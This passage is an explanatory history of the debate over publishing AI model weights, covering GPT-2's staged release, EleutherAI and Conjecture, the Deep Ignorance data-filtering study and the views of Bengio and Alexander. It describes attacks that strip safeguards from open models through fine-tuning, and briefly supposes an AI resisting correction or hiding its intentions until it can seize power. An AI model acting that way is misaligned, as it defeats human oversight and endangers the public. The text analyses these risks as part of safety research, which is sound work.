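Other critics objected to who could use the model. Zellers complained that OpenAI had shown journalists the full version while offering only a weak one to researchers who wanted to defend against disinformation. OpenAI began sharing the larger models with partners in May, but chose the partners itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford, later noted that auditors in such arrangements may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. It proposed that a neutral board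 decide who receives a model early.

Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, had helped develop the methods behind such models. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, estimated that another organisation would need at least a couple of months and up to about $100,000 to copy the model. He welcomed the delay because it gave people a warning, as security researchers do before they publish the details of a flaw. But he expected the worst misuse to come from a foreign government trying to sway an election. A government could easily afford to make a copy, while many of the small organisations that might help expose such a campaign could not. Howard concluded that he did not know whether OpenAI should publish the model.

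Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, argued for release in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He thought governments should restrict technology that causes physical destruction, such as nuclear weapons, but that the best protection against deceptive technology was for everyone to know about it. He thought Photoshop had done little damage because people had learned to distrust photographs. He also argued that OpenAI hadn't shown any danger. He wrote that none of its samples was good enough for direct misuse, and that in its best-known story, about a herd of unicorns, the animals had one horn in the first sentence and four in the second.

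Zhang had compared OpenAI's chosen examples with what he took to be its unselected ones, but Alec Radford, who led the work on GPT-2, told him that he had linked to the wrong page. Zhang added a correction saying that the real unselected samples were much closer in quality to the chosen ones. This weakened his evidence, but he did not change his conclusion. He suggested that OpenAI should commit to a release date if it really believed a delay was necessary.

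The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019) answered the comparison with Photoshop by arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. It defended OpenAI's choice, saying that AI research could not continue sustainably unless researchers considered how people would misuse their models.

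Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, gave the company's main defence to MIT Technology Review in August. He said the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one because none existed. On this view, GPT-2 did not have to be very dangerous, and it was better to practise on a model that could do little harm. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute, told the magazine he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

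OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 had some success as a rehearsal. Other developers copied it within months, and researchers still recommended staged release in 2023, according to Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's technical report on GPT-2. But a more dangerous model would also require a condition for stopping the release, which OpenAI had not set, and protection for weights that many people badly wanted, which OpenAI never had to provide. Stability AI faced that second problem in 2022, when it offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service first, intending to publish the weights later, and someone leaked them after 12 days.

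### Was the absence of misuse evidence of safety?

Nine months without observed misuse is good evidence that GPT-2 was safe only if OpenAI would probably have noticed any misuse. Suppose there was a 10% chance that GPT-2 was seriously dangerous, and a 30% chance that OpenAI would have noticed the harm if it was. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous, and 70 of those would show no sign of it, just like the 900 safe ones. After nine quiet months, the chance of danger would be 70 out of 970, or about 7%, which is only slightly lower than before. If OpenAI had a 90% chance of noticing the harm, the chance of danger would fall to about 1%.

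OpenAI's chance of noticing misuse was probably closer to the lower figure. Successful fake text looks like human text, and OpenAI said its detector was not good enough to work alone. OpenAI could see people discussing misuse on public forums, but a government running a disinformation campaign would not discuss it there. OpenAI also had less time to observe the larger versions. For the first three months, only the smallest version was public, and the 774-million-parameter version had been available for less than three months when OpenAI released the full one.

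The full model was not in public use during the nine months, so OpenAI had to judge its risk from the smaller versions. The credibility survey helped, because if the 774-million-parameter version was nearly as convincing and nobody had visibly misused it, the full model was less likely to cause a sudden increase in harm. OpenGPT-2 was a more direct comparison, but people had been able to download it for only a little over two months.

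OpenGPT-2 also gave OpenAI a better reason to publish GPT-2 than the lack of misuse did, because withholding it protected almost nobody once anyone could download a model of the same size and similar quality. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that others had released even larger models since August, but said it had kept to its schedule to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

OpenAI's decision to publish may therefore have been right even though it had little evidence about misuse. A lab with a more capable model, and no comparable model already public, would not have the same justification. For that lab, nine months without observed misuse would be weak evidence against a rare or well-hidden harm.

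### Clark's verdict five years later

Clark had signed the February announcement and later left OpenAI to help found Anthropic. In June 2024, he wrote in issue 375 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2024), that every misuse on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly much later and with much better models. He added that the effects had been milder than his team expected. He thought the most disruptive use of language models had probably been people filling the internet with low-grade text to make money, which the team had not foreseen.

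He thought the team had erred partly by imagining what an evil version of OpenAI would do. Few organisations had OpenAI's skill and money. Misuse became common only after companies built products that anyone could use, such as ChatGPT. This is another reason not to read much into the quiet months of 2019, since the people who would eventually misuse language models could not yet use them easily.

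Clark also accepted part of the critics' argument about evidence. He thought OpenAI's study of how people responded to synthetic news had made the discussion more concrete. But OpenAI had run no experiment to support its warning about impersonation, for example, which made its fears harder for outsiders to trust.

He suspected that withholding GPT-2 had encouraged people to copy it to prove OpenAI wrong. The Brown students' account gives this some support, since they said they built their version because OpenAI had withheld the model. Even if publishing GPT-2 in February had led to fewer copies, it would not have reduced access, because attackers could have had the original six months before the students released their version.

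Clark's last criticism was that nobody can control a technology that becomes cheaper so quickly. He took a public estimate that GPT-2 had cost $50,000 to train and put the cost in 2024 at $250. He doubled both figures to be cautious, which gave a 200-fold fall in five years. At that rate the cost halves about every eight months, so making a copy would have become slightly more than half cheaper during the nine months of staged release. The argument is strongest for a fixed level of capability. It applies less to the most advanced models, whose developers spend far more each year, and a short delay may still be valuable if defenders use it.

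The experience made him wary of licences for AI developers and of rules that would make large open-source models harder to deploy, because both relied on confident forecasts like the ones he had made in 2019. His employer sold closed models and might have gained from restrictions on open competitors, although it would also have had to obey any licensing rules. He still endorsed one recommendation from the original announcement, that governments should track how capable AI systems are becoming and how they affect society.

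## Connor Leahy and EleutherAI

Connor Leahy copied GPT-2 as a student in 2019 and kept the copy private. The next year he helped found EleutherAI, which set out to copy GPT-3 and publish the result. In 2022 he started a company that kept its research private by default. He explained each decision publicly at about the time he made it, so readers can see which of his premises had changed. EleutherAI continued to publish models after he left, and in 2025 it helped test a way of making them safer before release.

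### A release announced and withdrawn

Leahy trained his model on computing that Google gave researchers for free. He estimated that he had worked on it for about 200 hours and spent €600 to €800 on cloud services. Leahy (2019) announced in *GPT2, Counting Consciousness and the Curious Hacker*, on 6 June 2019, that he would publish the weights on 1 July. He argued that access to such models would help people learn to deal with misinformation. Relying on software to detect fake text, he wrote, would only move people's trust from their own judgement to a machine. He asked readers to show him where he was wrong.

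A week later he withdrew the plan in *The Hacker Learns to Trust*. He had spent an hour talking with Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu of OpenAI. He learned that the company had debated its decision more than its announcement suggested, but he still wasn't convinced that he should hold back. He changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

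Leahy's new argument was that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and by then researchers needed to be used to respecting each other's safety concerns. If a lab that delays a release can expect to be ridiculed or to have a rival copy its model, every lab has a reason to hurry. He therefore thought he should respect OpenAI's delay, although he stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2.

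Such a custom might matter because one group's mistake is enough to release a dangerous model. Suppose five groups can each publish a copy of the model, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this problem the unilateralist's curse. Deferring to whichever group is most worried reduces the danger, but it also lets one overcautious lab hold back harmless work.

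Leahy gave up little by withholding the model, because it turned out to be weaker than even the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had already published. He said its weakness had at first made him more inclined to release it, since most of the safety concerns no longer applied. He called his decision to withhold it mostly symbolic, a sign of good faith.

Attention from a famous laboratory may have helped win Leahy over, or he may have been glad not to publish a disappointing model. But he openly admitted the failure, and his conversation with OpenAI's staff had not been enough to change his decision. He also reported that many of the people who wrote to him, perhaps most, supported publication.

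Leahy changed his view of how his release would affect trust between laboratories, though he had received no new measurement of GPT-2's risks. The custom he hoped to encourage did not last long in this case, because the Brown students published their copy in August.

### The case for copying GPT-3

EleutherAI began in July 2020, a month after OpenAI put GPT-3 behind an API. Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao set up a server on the chat platform Discord, where volunteers could work together on a public copy of GPT-3. The volunteers released the Pile, a large collection of training text, at the end of that year. In 2021 they published GPT-Neo, with up to 2.7 billion parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. GPT-NeoX-20B followed in early 2022 and was for a time the largest open-source language model, although it was about a ninth the size of GPT-3.

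In VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open-source OpenAI's GPT-3*, Leahy said that convincing digital content would keep getting cheaper to produce whether or not his group released a model. But he said the group could change who had access, so that academics and others with little money could study such models and EleutherAI could do its own safety research.

EleutherAI gave its full reasoning in 2021 in *Why Release a Large Language Model*. Its first argument was that some safety research requires the weights of a large model, because researchers cannot examine a model's internal workings through an API and some abilities worth studying appear only in larger models. GPT-3 had existed for some time without causing a catastrophe, so the group was confident that models of that size could not end the world. It thought researchers should use the time before more dangerous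 models arrived to do this research.

This reasoning is stronger for loss of human control than for deliberate misuse. If a model of GPT-3's size could escape human control, its developers would probably have seen some sign of it. But people had used GPT-3 only under OpenAI's supervision, so its record is weaker evidence of how they would use such a model without supervision.

EleutherAI's second argument was that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published its paper, which showed that anyone with enough money could get similar results by enlarging a known design. Companies in several countries were already building comparable models, and EleutherAI cited OpenAI's own estimate that it led them by six months at best. The group also expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause more than 99% of the harm, and thought trying to keep the technology from them was futile.

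Neither percentage came from a measurement. The group also wrote that if volunteers with donated computing could build such a model, almost anyone could, but the volunteers never built one as large as GPT-3. The claim about the worst 1% also fits poorly with Clark's later view that the main disruption had come from people mass-producing text for money. However, those people mostly needed a product that was easy to use, not EleutherAI's weights.

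Finally, the group argued that withholding models would not protect society from misinformation, because troll farms were already cheap and social media algorithms were spreading falsehoods without language models. Some companies sold access through an API and called this a safety measure, which EleutherAI compared to "security theatre". It thought researchers should study attacks and develop defences against them.

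The post made an exception for a model of unprecedented size, "say one quadrillion parameters", which EleutherAI would not release because nobody could know what it might do. That would be more than 5,000 times the size of GPT-3, and the post did not name a limit between the two. Leahy later described a stricter rule, under which EleutherAI would not publish any model that surpassed the best existing ones. He also said the group had kept at least two discoveries to itself for a time, including that models solve problems better when they write out their reasoning first.

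The post did not revisit Leahy's 2019 argument that researchers should respect one another's decisions to hold back. By 2021 OpenAI was selling access to the model it was withholding, which may have made its caution seem to deserve less deference. But the reasons Leahy gave were that researchers would learn a great deal from having the weights and that withholding a copy of GPT-3 would protect almost nobody.

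Events partly supported Leahy. In an interview after he left EleutherAI's day-to-day work, he cited David Bau's laboratory, which had studied the inner workings of GPT-J, and the safety organisation Redwood Research, which had used GPT-Neo models. He acknowledged that releasing GPT-J might have been a mistake, but he did not think it was.

### Secrecy at Conjecture

In March 2022, Leahy and two others founded Conjecture, a company that researched how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, according to its *A Retrospective After 8 Months of Work*. Its founding announcement called its approach to publication "non-disclosure-by-default". When a reader asked whether this was a change of mind, Leahy replied that it was a bit of a change. He explained that EleutherAI had never published everything, but an open community of volunteers had found it hard to contain a risky discovery. Conjecture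 would not release models by default, though it might make exceptions after consulting outside researchers.

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (July 2022) covered any information that could speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, such as a faster way to train a neural network. Staff were not even to reveal that the company was interested in a technique someone else had published, because this might draw attention to the technique.

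Every project was to be classed as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list could know about a secret project, while a private one could be open to a group, such as the staff of another safety organisation. Leahy, as coordinator, had access to everything. Before a private project became public, all its members had to agree, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders had to approve. Anyone who leaked deliberately, including the company's leaders, would lose their job.

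Conjecture used arithmetic to explain why it restricted information even among its own staff. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. At 95% each it falls to 21%, and at 90% to 4%. If only five people were told, the chance at 95% each would be 77%. The calculation assumes that people leak independently, but telling fewer people reduces the risk even without that assumption.

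This policy depended heavily on how fast Leahy expected AI to progress. Conjecture wrote that AGI was not many years away and that companies were racing towards it. Leahy said in the interview that even a 30% chance of AGI within five years was enough to determine what the company should do now. On that view, a discovery that sped up other developers by a few months could take away a noticeable part of the time left for safety research.

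The policy also followed from Leahy's belief at EleutherAI that almost all the damage from GPT-3 came from showing that it was possible. If so, releasing a copy would do little harm, but revealing a new idea might do a lot. EleutherAI was mostly reproducing others' work, while Conjecture expected to discover its own methods, since research that makes a model more obedient often makes it more capable as well. Leahy could therefore defend both the release of GPT-J and the secrecy at Conjecture without contradicting himself.

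His interests had changed too. Conjecture hoped to sell products, and businesses commonly keep their best techniques secret. Leahy said he chose to run it for profit because that would help with hiring and provide lasting funds. His fears and his company's commercial interest both favoured secrecy, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The policy was at least more specific than OpenAI's founding emails. It named the person who would decide and the people who had to consent, and it required any technical project that might conceivably improve AI capabilities to begin as a secret.

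Leahy has since moved into public campaigning. According to Wikiwand's *Connor Leahy*, he led Conjecture until 2026, has testified before Canada's House of Commons, and is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that aims to prevent superintelligent AI from causing human extinction. This campaign is about whether anyone should build superintelligent AI, so someone could support it and still favour publishing the weights of much weaker models.

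### EleutherAI's other answer

EleutherAI became a nonprofit and kept publishing under Stella Biderman and others. In a statement to the US Senate, Biderman said the group's founders had felt that withholding GPT-3 stifled innovation and research on the model's limitations and biases. But by 2025, the group was paying more attention to what people might do with a release. In its blog post *Deep Ignorance*, it wrote that safeguards were becoming more important as open-weight models approached the most capable closed ones. It complained that developers were borrowing methods designed for APIs, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, which anyone with the weights could undo.

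The post summarised *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The study tested whether removing hazardous biology from the training text would keep a model from learning it. If so, someone who removed the model's refusals would still get little hazardous biology from it.

The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the same amount of text. Their first filter searched more than 400 million documents for 6,178 technical terms and flagged any document containing at least two. In a test it caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The stricter version deleted every flagged document, which removed about 8% of the main training set. The other version used a small language model to select which flagged documents to delete.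 Even when the researchers used this second stage throughout, filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

The researchers measured the result with questions about biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Multiple-choice tests can overstate a model's knowledge. On the original questions, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a second test in which the model rated each answer separately and could not compare them. Random guessing scores 25% on both tests.

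| Filter in main training | Filter in final stage | Hazard questions, multiple choice | Hazard questions, answers rated separately | General ability, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Terms only | Terms only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Terms only | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Both stages | Terms only | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

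The filtered models did little better than guessing on the harder test, but on the multiple-choice questions they kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance, or slightly more. O'Brien and colleagues suspected that models can learn general tricks for such questions, so it is unclear how much of the remaining advantage comes from knowledge of biology.

Filtering did little harm to general ability. The strictest filter lowered the average score on four tests by half a point. The best filtered model scored almost two points higher than the unfiltered one, but nearly all of that gain came from a single test of predicting the last word of a passage, so it is weak evidence that filtering improves a model. The four tests would also miss some losses, such as a poorer understanding of legitimate virology.

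The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) from scientific papers like those the questions were based on. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. All the models improved, but the filtered ones still scored below the unfiltered model afterward. For comparison, the team tested circuit breaking, a method that retrains a finished model to scramble its processing of a dangerous subject. It failed after a small amount of the same fine-tuning. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid it, while the filtered models learned nothing hazardous from those articles.

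This only delays a determined attacker, who could continue for longer. The attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, which would cost less than $150, assuming $4 an hour for each chip. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that someone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands. They thought good data would be harder to obtain, because the hazard questions and the accompanying papers had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to prepare. That cost would discourage an amateur much more than a government. In its blog post, the group therefore claimed only resistance to tampering, and hoped this would be enough against people who had little data.

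Filtering also failed when the researchers supplied the missing information. They used another AI model to help write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. A model connected to a search engine could therefore look up much of what its developer had removed. O'Brien and colleagues replied that a person could use the same search engine directly, so the model might add little. This is less reassuring if the difficult part is understanding and combining the search results. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model helped stop it from using supplied text, but none of the defences held when the attacker also fine-tuned the model.

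Filtering may not work for every kind of harm. Filtering out toxic text has not reliably prevented models from producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that this is because insulting someone requires no precise knowledge, whereas a laboratory technique depends on facts found in relatively few documents. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reported that another team had found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Developers disclose so little about their filters that it is hard to know why. Casper and colleagues also considered it an open question whether filtering could remove a model's hacking skills without harming its closely related ability to defend computers.

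Leahy had been deciding whether to publish models and ideas, whereas filtering changes the model that is published. Researchers still receive complete weights and can study or adapt them, but the model is less useful to people who want help with a biological weapon. This partly answers the objection that a release is permanent, because the developer no longer depends on a safeguard that users can quickly remove. Filtering does not help with a danger the developer failed to anticipate, and correcting a bad filter may mean retraining the model from the beginning.

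The value of filtering also depends on other developers, because if one of them publishes an equally capable model trained on unfiltered text, an attacker can use that instead. EleutherAI's 2021 argument that others would build the technology anyway therefore applies to filtering as well as to secrecy. EleutherAI had an interest in finding that open-weight models could be made safer, since its work depends on being able to release them, but it published the models and invited others to try to break the safeguards. As a precaution, the researchers did not publish their dataset of filtered text.

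## Yoshua Bengio and the early critics of openness

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. For most of his career he assumed that scientists should share their discoveries, but in 2023 he began to argue that developers should not publish the weights of sufficiently capable models. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, attacked OpenAI's plan for openness within days of the lab's launch in December 2015, but in August 2026 he declared himself neutral on open weights.

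### What the early critics feared

In *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015), Scott Alexander imagined a race between two developers. Dr Good tests his AI until he is confident it is safe, while Dr Amoral, who only wants to finish first, skips the tests and works faster. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would join Dr Good and give him a large lead. If Dr Good publishes his design, he loses that lead, because Dr Amoral or any other careless developer can download it, run it on a supercomputer and switch on a superhuman AI while Dr Good is still testing.

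Alexander assumed a hard takeoff. He guessed that once researchers understood the basic principles of intelligence, they could get from the level of a cow to that of a human, and then far beyond, mostly by adding zeros to the number of simulated neurons. He also assumed that a powerful AI might pursue goals its designers had not intended and resist correction. He granted that if progress were slow and control easy, openness would usefully stop one company from gaining too much power. But he thought governments could deal with such a company, and that a monopoly was a minor danger compared with extinction. Sutskever summarised this essay in his January 2016 email about OpenAI becoming less open.

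Nick Bostrom's analysis was more mixed. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), he concluded that almost any increase in openness looked good in the near term, because more people could use existing techniques. In the long term, he still favoured publishing safety methods and the goals of AI projects, but he was more worried about publishing code and science, because this could make the race between AI developers closer. If making a finished AI safe takes another six months, a laboratory with a year's lead can do the work, but one with a month's lead must either skip it or let a rival overtake. But he also thought that outsiders might judge an AI's safety with less bias than its developers, and that openness would make it harder for a small group to seize control of the future.

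He also saw that openness's effect on power depends on whether ideas or computers are scarce. In a footnote he supposed that building advanced AI requires several separate ideas, and that each researcher finds each idea at a fixed rate. If one person has a 9.5% chance of finding a particular idea in a given period, ten people working together have a 63% chance. The group is 6.6 times as likely as the individual to find a single missing idea, but about 290 times as likely to find three. Open research leaves fewer ideas for each group to find alone, so it improves a small group's chances. If computers are scarce instead, openness favours whoever can afford the most of them, usually the governments and companies that already have power.

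Krakovna (2016) noted in *Clopen AI* that safety researchers were already divided about openness. But this early debate was mainly about publishing code, algorithms and scientific ideas. Neither Alexander nor Bostrom separately considered what would happen if a developer published a trained model's weights.

### What changed Bengio's mind

In August 2023, Bengio described his change of mind in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He wrote that before that year "it never even crossed my mind" to ask whether some knowledge was dangerous or some code should not be in everyone's hands. This is a recollection, and people who have changed their minds may exaggerate the contrast. If his account is accurate, his earlier belief in openness was closer to a habit than to a considered judgement about releasing models.

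Bengio already knew the main argument for caution from reading a draft of *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book about the danger of losing control of superhuman AI. He understood the reasoning but still thought AI research was on a good path. He supported rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, and the systems in his own laboratory seemed too incompetent to be a threat.

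When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Bengio first looked for and found failures, but within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it used language. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in deliberate reasoning, which he had spent years trying to add to neural networks. He thought OpenAI had probably achieved this without any fundamentally new design, mostly through more computing power and more or better data. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, published in June 2023, he wrote that the two models had led him to cut his estimate of the time until superhuman AI from between 20 and 100 years to between 5 and 20 years.

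These models were good evidence about when human-level AI might arrive, because such rapid progress was more likely if it was near than if it was a century away. They were much weaker evidence about whether to publish weights, and for that Bengio relied on two other observations. Fine-tuning could turn a harmless model into a malicious one with little data and at almost no cost, and a free program called AutoGPT had shown how easily someone could make a chatbot act on the internet by itself. Fine-tuning bears directly on release, but Bengio had no measurement of how much harm an open-weight model would add. He told the US Senate that July that non-experts had coaxed a model into giving advice on designing pandemic pathogens, but that model was GPT-4, which was closed.

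In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio said he had known some of the arguments for years but took them seriously only when he thought about the future of his children and grandchild. He had no model to sell, and changing his mind meant accepting that his life's work might be harmful. His warnings have since brought him influence, and he now directs the research of LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI. He also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which states that it does not necessarily represent the chair's views, so it is poor evidence of his own position on open weights.

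### Where Bengio draws the line

In the June 2023 list, Bengio wrote that society should consider keeping the code and weights of large general-purpose models private, along with some of the developers' engineering methods, if people could turn the models into weapons. Ideally, he wrote, neutral international organisations would hold such systems.

He offered a formula for the danger. Let A be the chance that within ten years a midsize company could afford to build a superhuman AI. If that happens, B is the chance that someone deliberately gives one a catastrophic goal, C the chance that someone's instructions make one autonomous and dangerously misaligned, and D the chance that existing defences prevent a catastrophe. The overall risk is

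A × [1 − (1 − B)(1 − C)] × (1 − D).

Bengio added that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk by almost as much. This is roughly true if few people would misuse the system. Suppose a million people have access and each has a one-in-a-million chance of giving it a catastrophic goal. The chance that at least one of them does is 63%. With 1,000 people, it falls to 0.1%, which is about 630 times lower. If each person's chance is ten times higher, the same restriction reduces the risk by a factor of only about 100. These reductions also depend on no other developer publishing an equivalent system.

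The next month, Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, proposed that only licensed people and organisations should have access to the code and weights of advanced models "beyond a critical threshold of competency". He did not specify the threshold. To stop a few companies from gaining too much power, he wanted a substantial fraction of licence holders to be obliged to spread the benefits. He also wanted research on AI safety and governance to remain open to everyone, although secure laboratories would develop countermeasures against rogue AI, some of them classified. Seger and colleagues (2023) similarly concluded that highly capable models might soon be too risky to open-source, at least at first.

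Bengio has never opposed every release. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), he allowed that publishing current models might do more good than harm for safety, since academics could study them and they did not yet seem powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. He compared publishing future models to posting the genome of an extremely dangerous virus. He called the question of whether freely shared knowledge is always good "painful for me", and thought elected governments, not chief executives, should decide where to draw the line.

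Bengio proposed giving trustworthy researchers access to the code of powerful systems, with technical measures to stop them from taking copies. This would keep much of the scientific benefit of openness, but not the benefits to users and smaller companies.

Bengio's research group uses open-weight models, and in his 2025 talk he said that publishing them speeds up safety research and shares power. He also co-wrote Casper and colleagues' paper on open technical problems. According to *Yoshua Bengio*, a profile by the research group FAR.AI, the paper calls for openness in research methods and evaluations as well as in weights.

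In April 2026 Anthropic gave only a small group of companies access to Claude Mythos, a model that could find thousands of unknown software flaws. Bengio objected that "private individuals are deciding the fate of infrastructure for everyone else", and called for a regulator and an international agreement. But Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation* that Bengio also warned that open models could eventually be more dangerous than Mythos, because users can remove their safeguards. He still thought open systems brought transparency and democratic benefits. His position therefore doesn't match the commercial interest of either closed or open developers.

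Bengio had become more optimistic about AI by then because of his own research, according to Fortune (2026). He hopes to build a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts without having goals. In 2023 he had written that society needed to restrict only those superhuman systems that were not demonstrably safe, so success might make him willing to release more systems. However, he had also pointed out that someone could easily turn a goal-free AI into an agent by writing a program around it. Such an AI may therefore be safe under its developer's control but unsafe to publish.

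### Hinton's comparison with nuclear weapons

Bengio's June 2023 list quotes Hinton as asking, "How do you feel about the open-source development of nuclear weapons?" Hinton, like Bengio, became more alarmed about AI after ChatGPT, but he did not necessarily change his view on publication. Without an earlier defence of open weights to compare it with, his 2023 position is not clearly a reversal.

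Alexander had already made the comparison in his 2015 essay, where he imagined a group that feared one country would monopolise the atomic bomb and so sent every household instructions for building one from car parts. He and Bengio both argued that the more people have a means of mass destruction, the more likely someone is to use it. But models, unlike nuclear weapons, have many peaceful uses, including defending computers against attack. The comparison is therefore convincing only for a model that people already have good reason to think is extremely dangerous, and the dispute is usually about whether a particular model is that dangerous. Bengio noted that AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons because anyone can download software, whereas building a bomb requires nuclear material.

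### Alexander's second essay

Alexander returned to the subject in August 2026, after large technology companies signed an open letter supporting open-weight models. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he explained that he and others had objected to OpenAI's original plan because they did not yet know about computing, training or scaling. They had expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone with an open model "could be their own frontier lab". But people with the weights, he wrote, can use a model but not improve on it.

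Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, argued in reply to the first essay that the first human-level AI would require a certain scale of computing resources. Models have become increasingly expensive over the past decade, which gives this argument much more support than it had in 2016.

Alexander's 2015 guess about adding zeros was partly right, since enlarging models did make them far more capable, but he didn't account for how expensive each tenfold increase would be. His Dr Amoral already owned a supercomputer, though, so his argument still applies to a rich, careless developer who obtains someone else's training methods. It is much weaker when applied to a hobbyist who downloads finished weights.

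People with a model's weights can also improve on it by fine-tuning it. Bengio raised a more serious concern in 2024, that an AI as good as the best human AI researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies, all working on its successor. If a developer published such a model, anyone who downloaded it could use the copies as a research staff. They would still be limited by the computing power needed to run the copies and train the next model, but they might not be limited by expertise.

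On the danger of AI escaping human control, Alexander reasoned that the best closed models were about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones. If closed developers learned to control their systems, they would have that long to warn everyone and prepare before an equally capable open model appeared. Bostrom's imaginary laboratory also needed six months for its safety work. But the lead over open models would not let a closed developer pause if other closed developers were only weeks behind, and the time to prepare would shrink if open-weight models caught up.

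Alexander worried more about deliberate misuse, but thought governments would act in time. He thought they prepare badly for disasters but react quickly, or overreact, once one has happened. If criminals used open-weight models to do billions of dollars of damage by hacking, he expected governments to ban such models long before the internet collapsed. He found bioterrorism scarier, but most attackers had been incompetent, and the median attack on Wikipedia's list of non-state incidents killed nobody. He expected AI to double the deadliness of such attacks before it multiplied it by 1,000, and expected the first small AI-assisted attack to cause a panic. He made an exception for an AI planning to seize power, which would give no warning because it would hide its intentions until it was ready.

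He also had a political reason for his neutrality. Supporters of open weights were numerous and determined, and he thought that people worried about AI would use up their influence fighting them and still lose. He shared some of the supporters' hopes, since open weights let users own their AI instead of depending on a company's permission. But he doubted that open weights could last, and wrote that he would be shocked if defenders managed to prevent even a small disaster. His neutrality therefore reflects both a changed belief about what publishing weights allows and a judgement about which campaigns are worth fighting.

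Other critics have not softened their views. In summer 2026 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #176 Part 2*, still used the heading "Open Weight Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This".

### If the warning comes too late

Alexander himself named the strongest objection to his argument. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no attempted attack after AI makes bioterrorism twice as deadly but before it makes it 1,000 times as deadly.

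Going from 2 to 1,000 takes about nine doublings. That is four and a half years if AI's effect on deadliness doubles every six months, or a year and a half if it doubles every two months. Suppose AI-assisted attacks happen at random, once every two years on average, and the public notices each one. The chance of no warning is then about 11% in the slower case and 47% in the faster one. Alexander replied that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. At two attacks a year, the chance of no warning would fall to about 5% even in the faster case. He also expected hacking to alarm people first. His argument depends heavily on the real rates, which nobody knows.

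Alexander did not discuss a further problem. A ban cannot recall published copies, so the warning must come before anyone publishes a model that is too dangerous, which may be well before anyone misuses one. If AI is improving slowly, the latest published model will be only slightly more dangerous than the one that caused the alarm, but if it is improving quickly, a much more dangerous one may already be on thousands of private machines.

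Bengio told the Senate in 2023 that governments should not wait for a disaster before acting. He argued the next year that an attacker can choose the weapon with the greatest advantage over defenders, such as a pathogen that spreads while they are still looking for a cure. Alexander's confidence is based partly on past attackers, who mostly used agents such as anthrax and ricin that are hard to use on a large scale. If the first successful AI-assisted attack used a contagious disease, it might not be small.

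### The same decade from two starting points

Bengio and Alexander both learned from the 2010s and early 2020s that developers could make AI much more capable by enlarging existing kinds of systems. Bengio concluded that dangerous AI might be only years away, because it might not need many new discoveries. Alexander had feared a sudden leap since 2015, but he had not known that enlarging systems would be so expensive, which limited who could build the next model.

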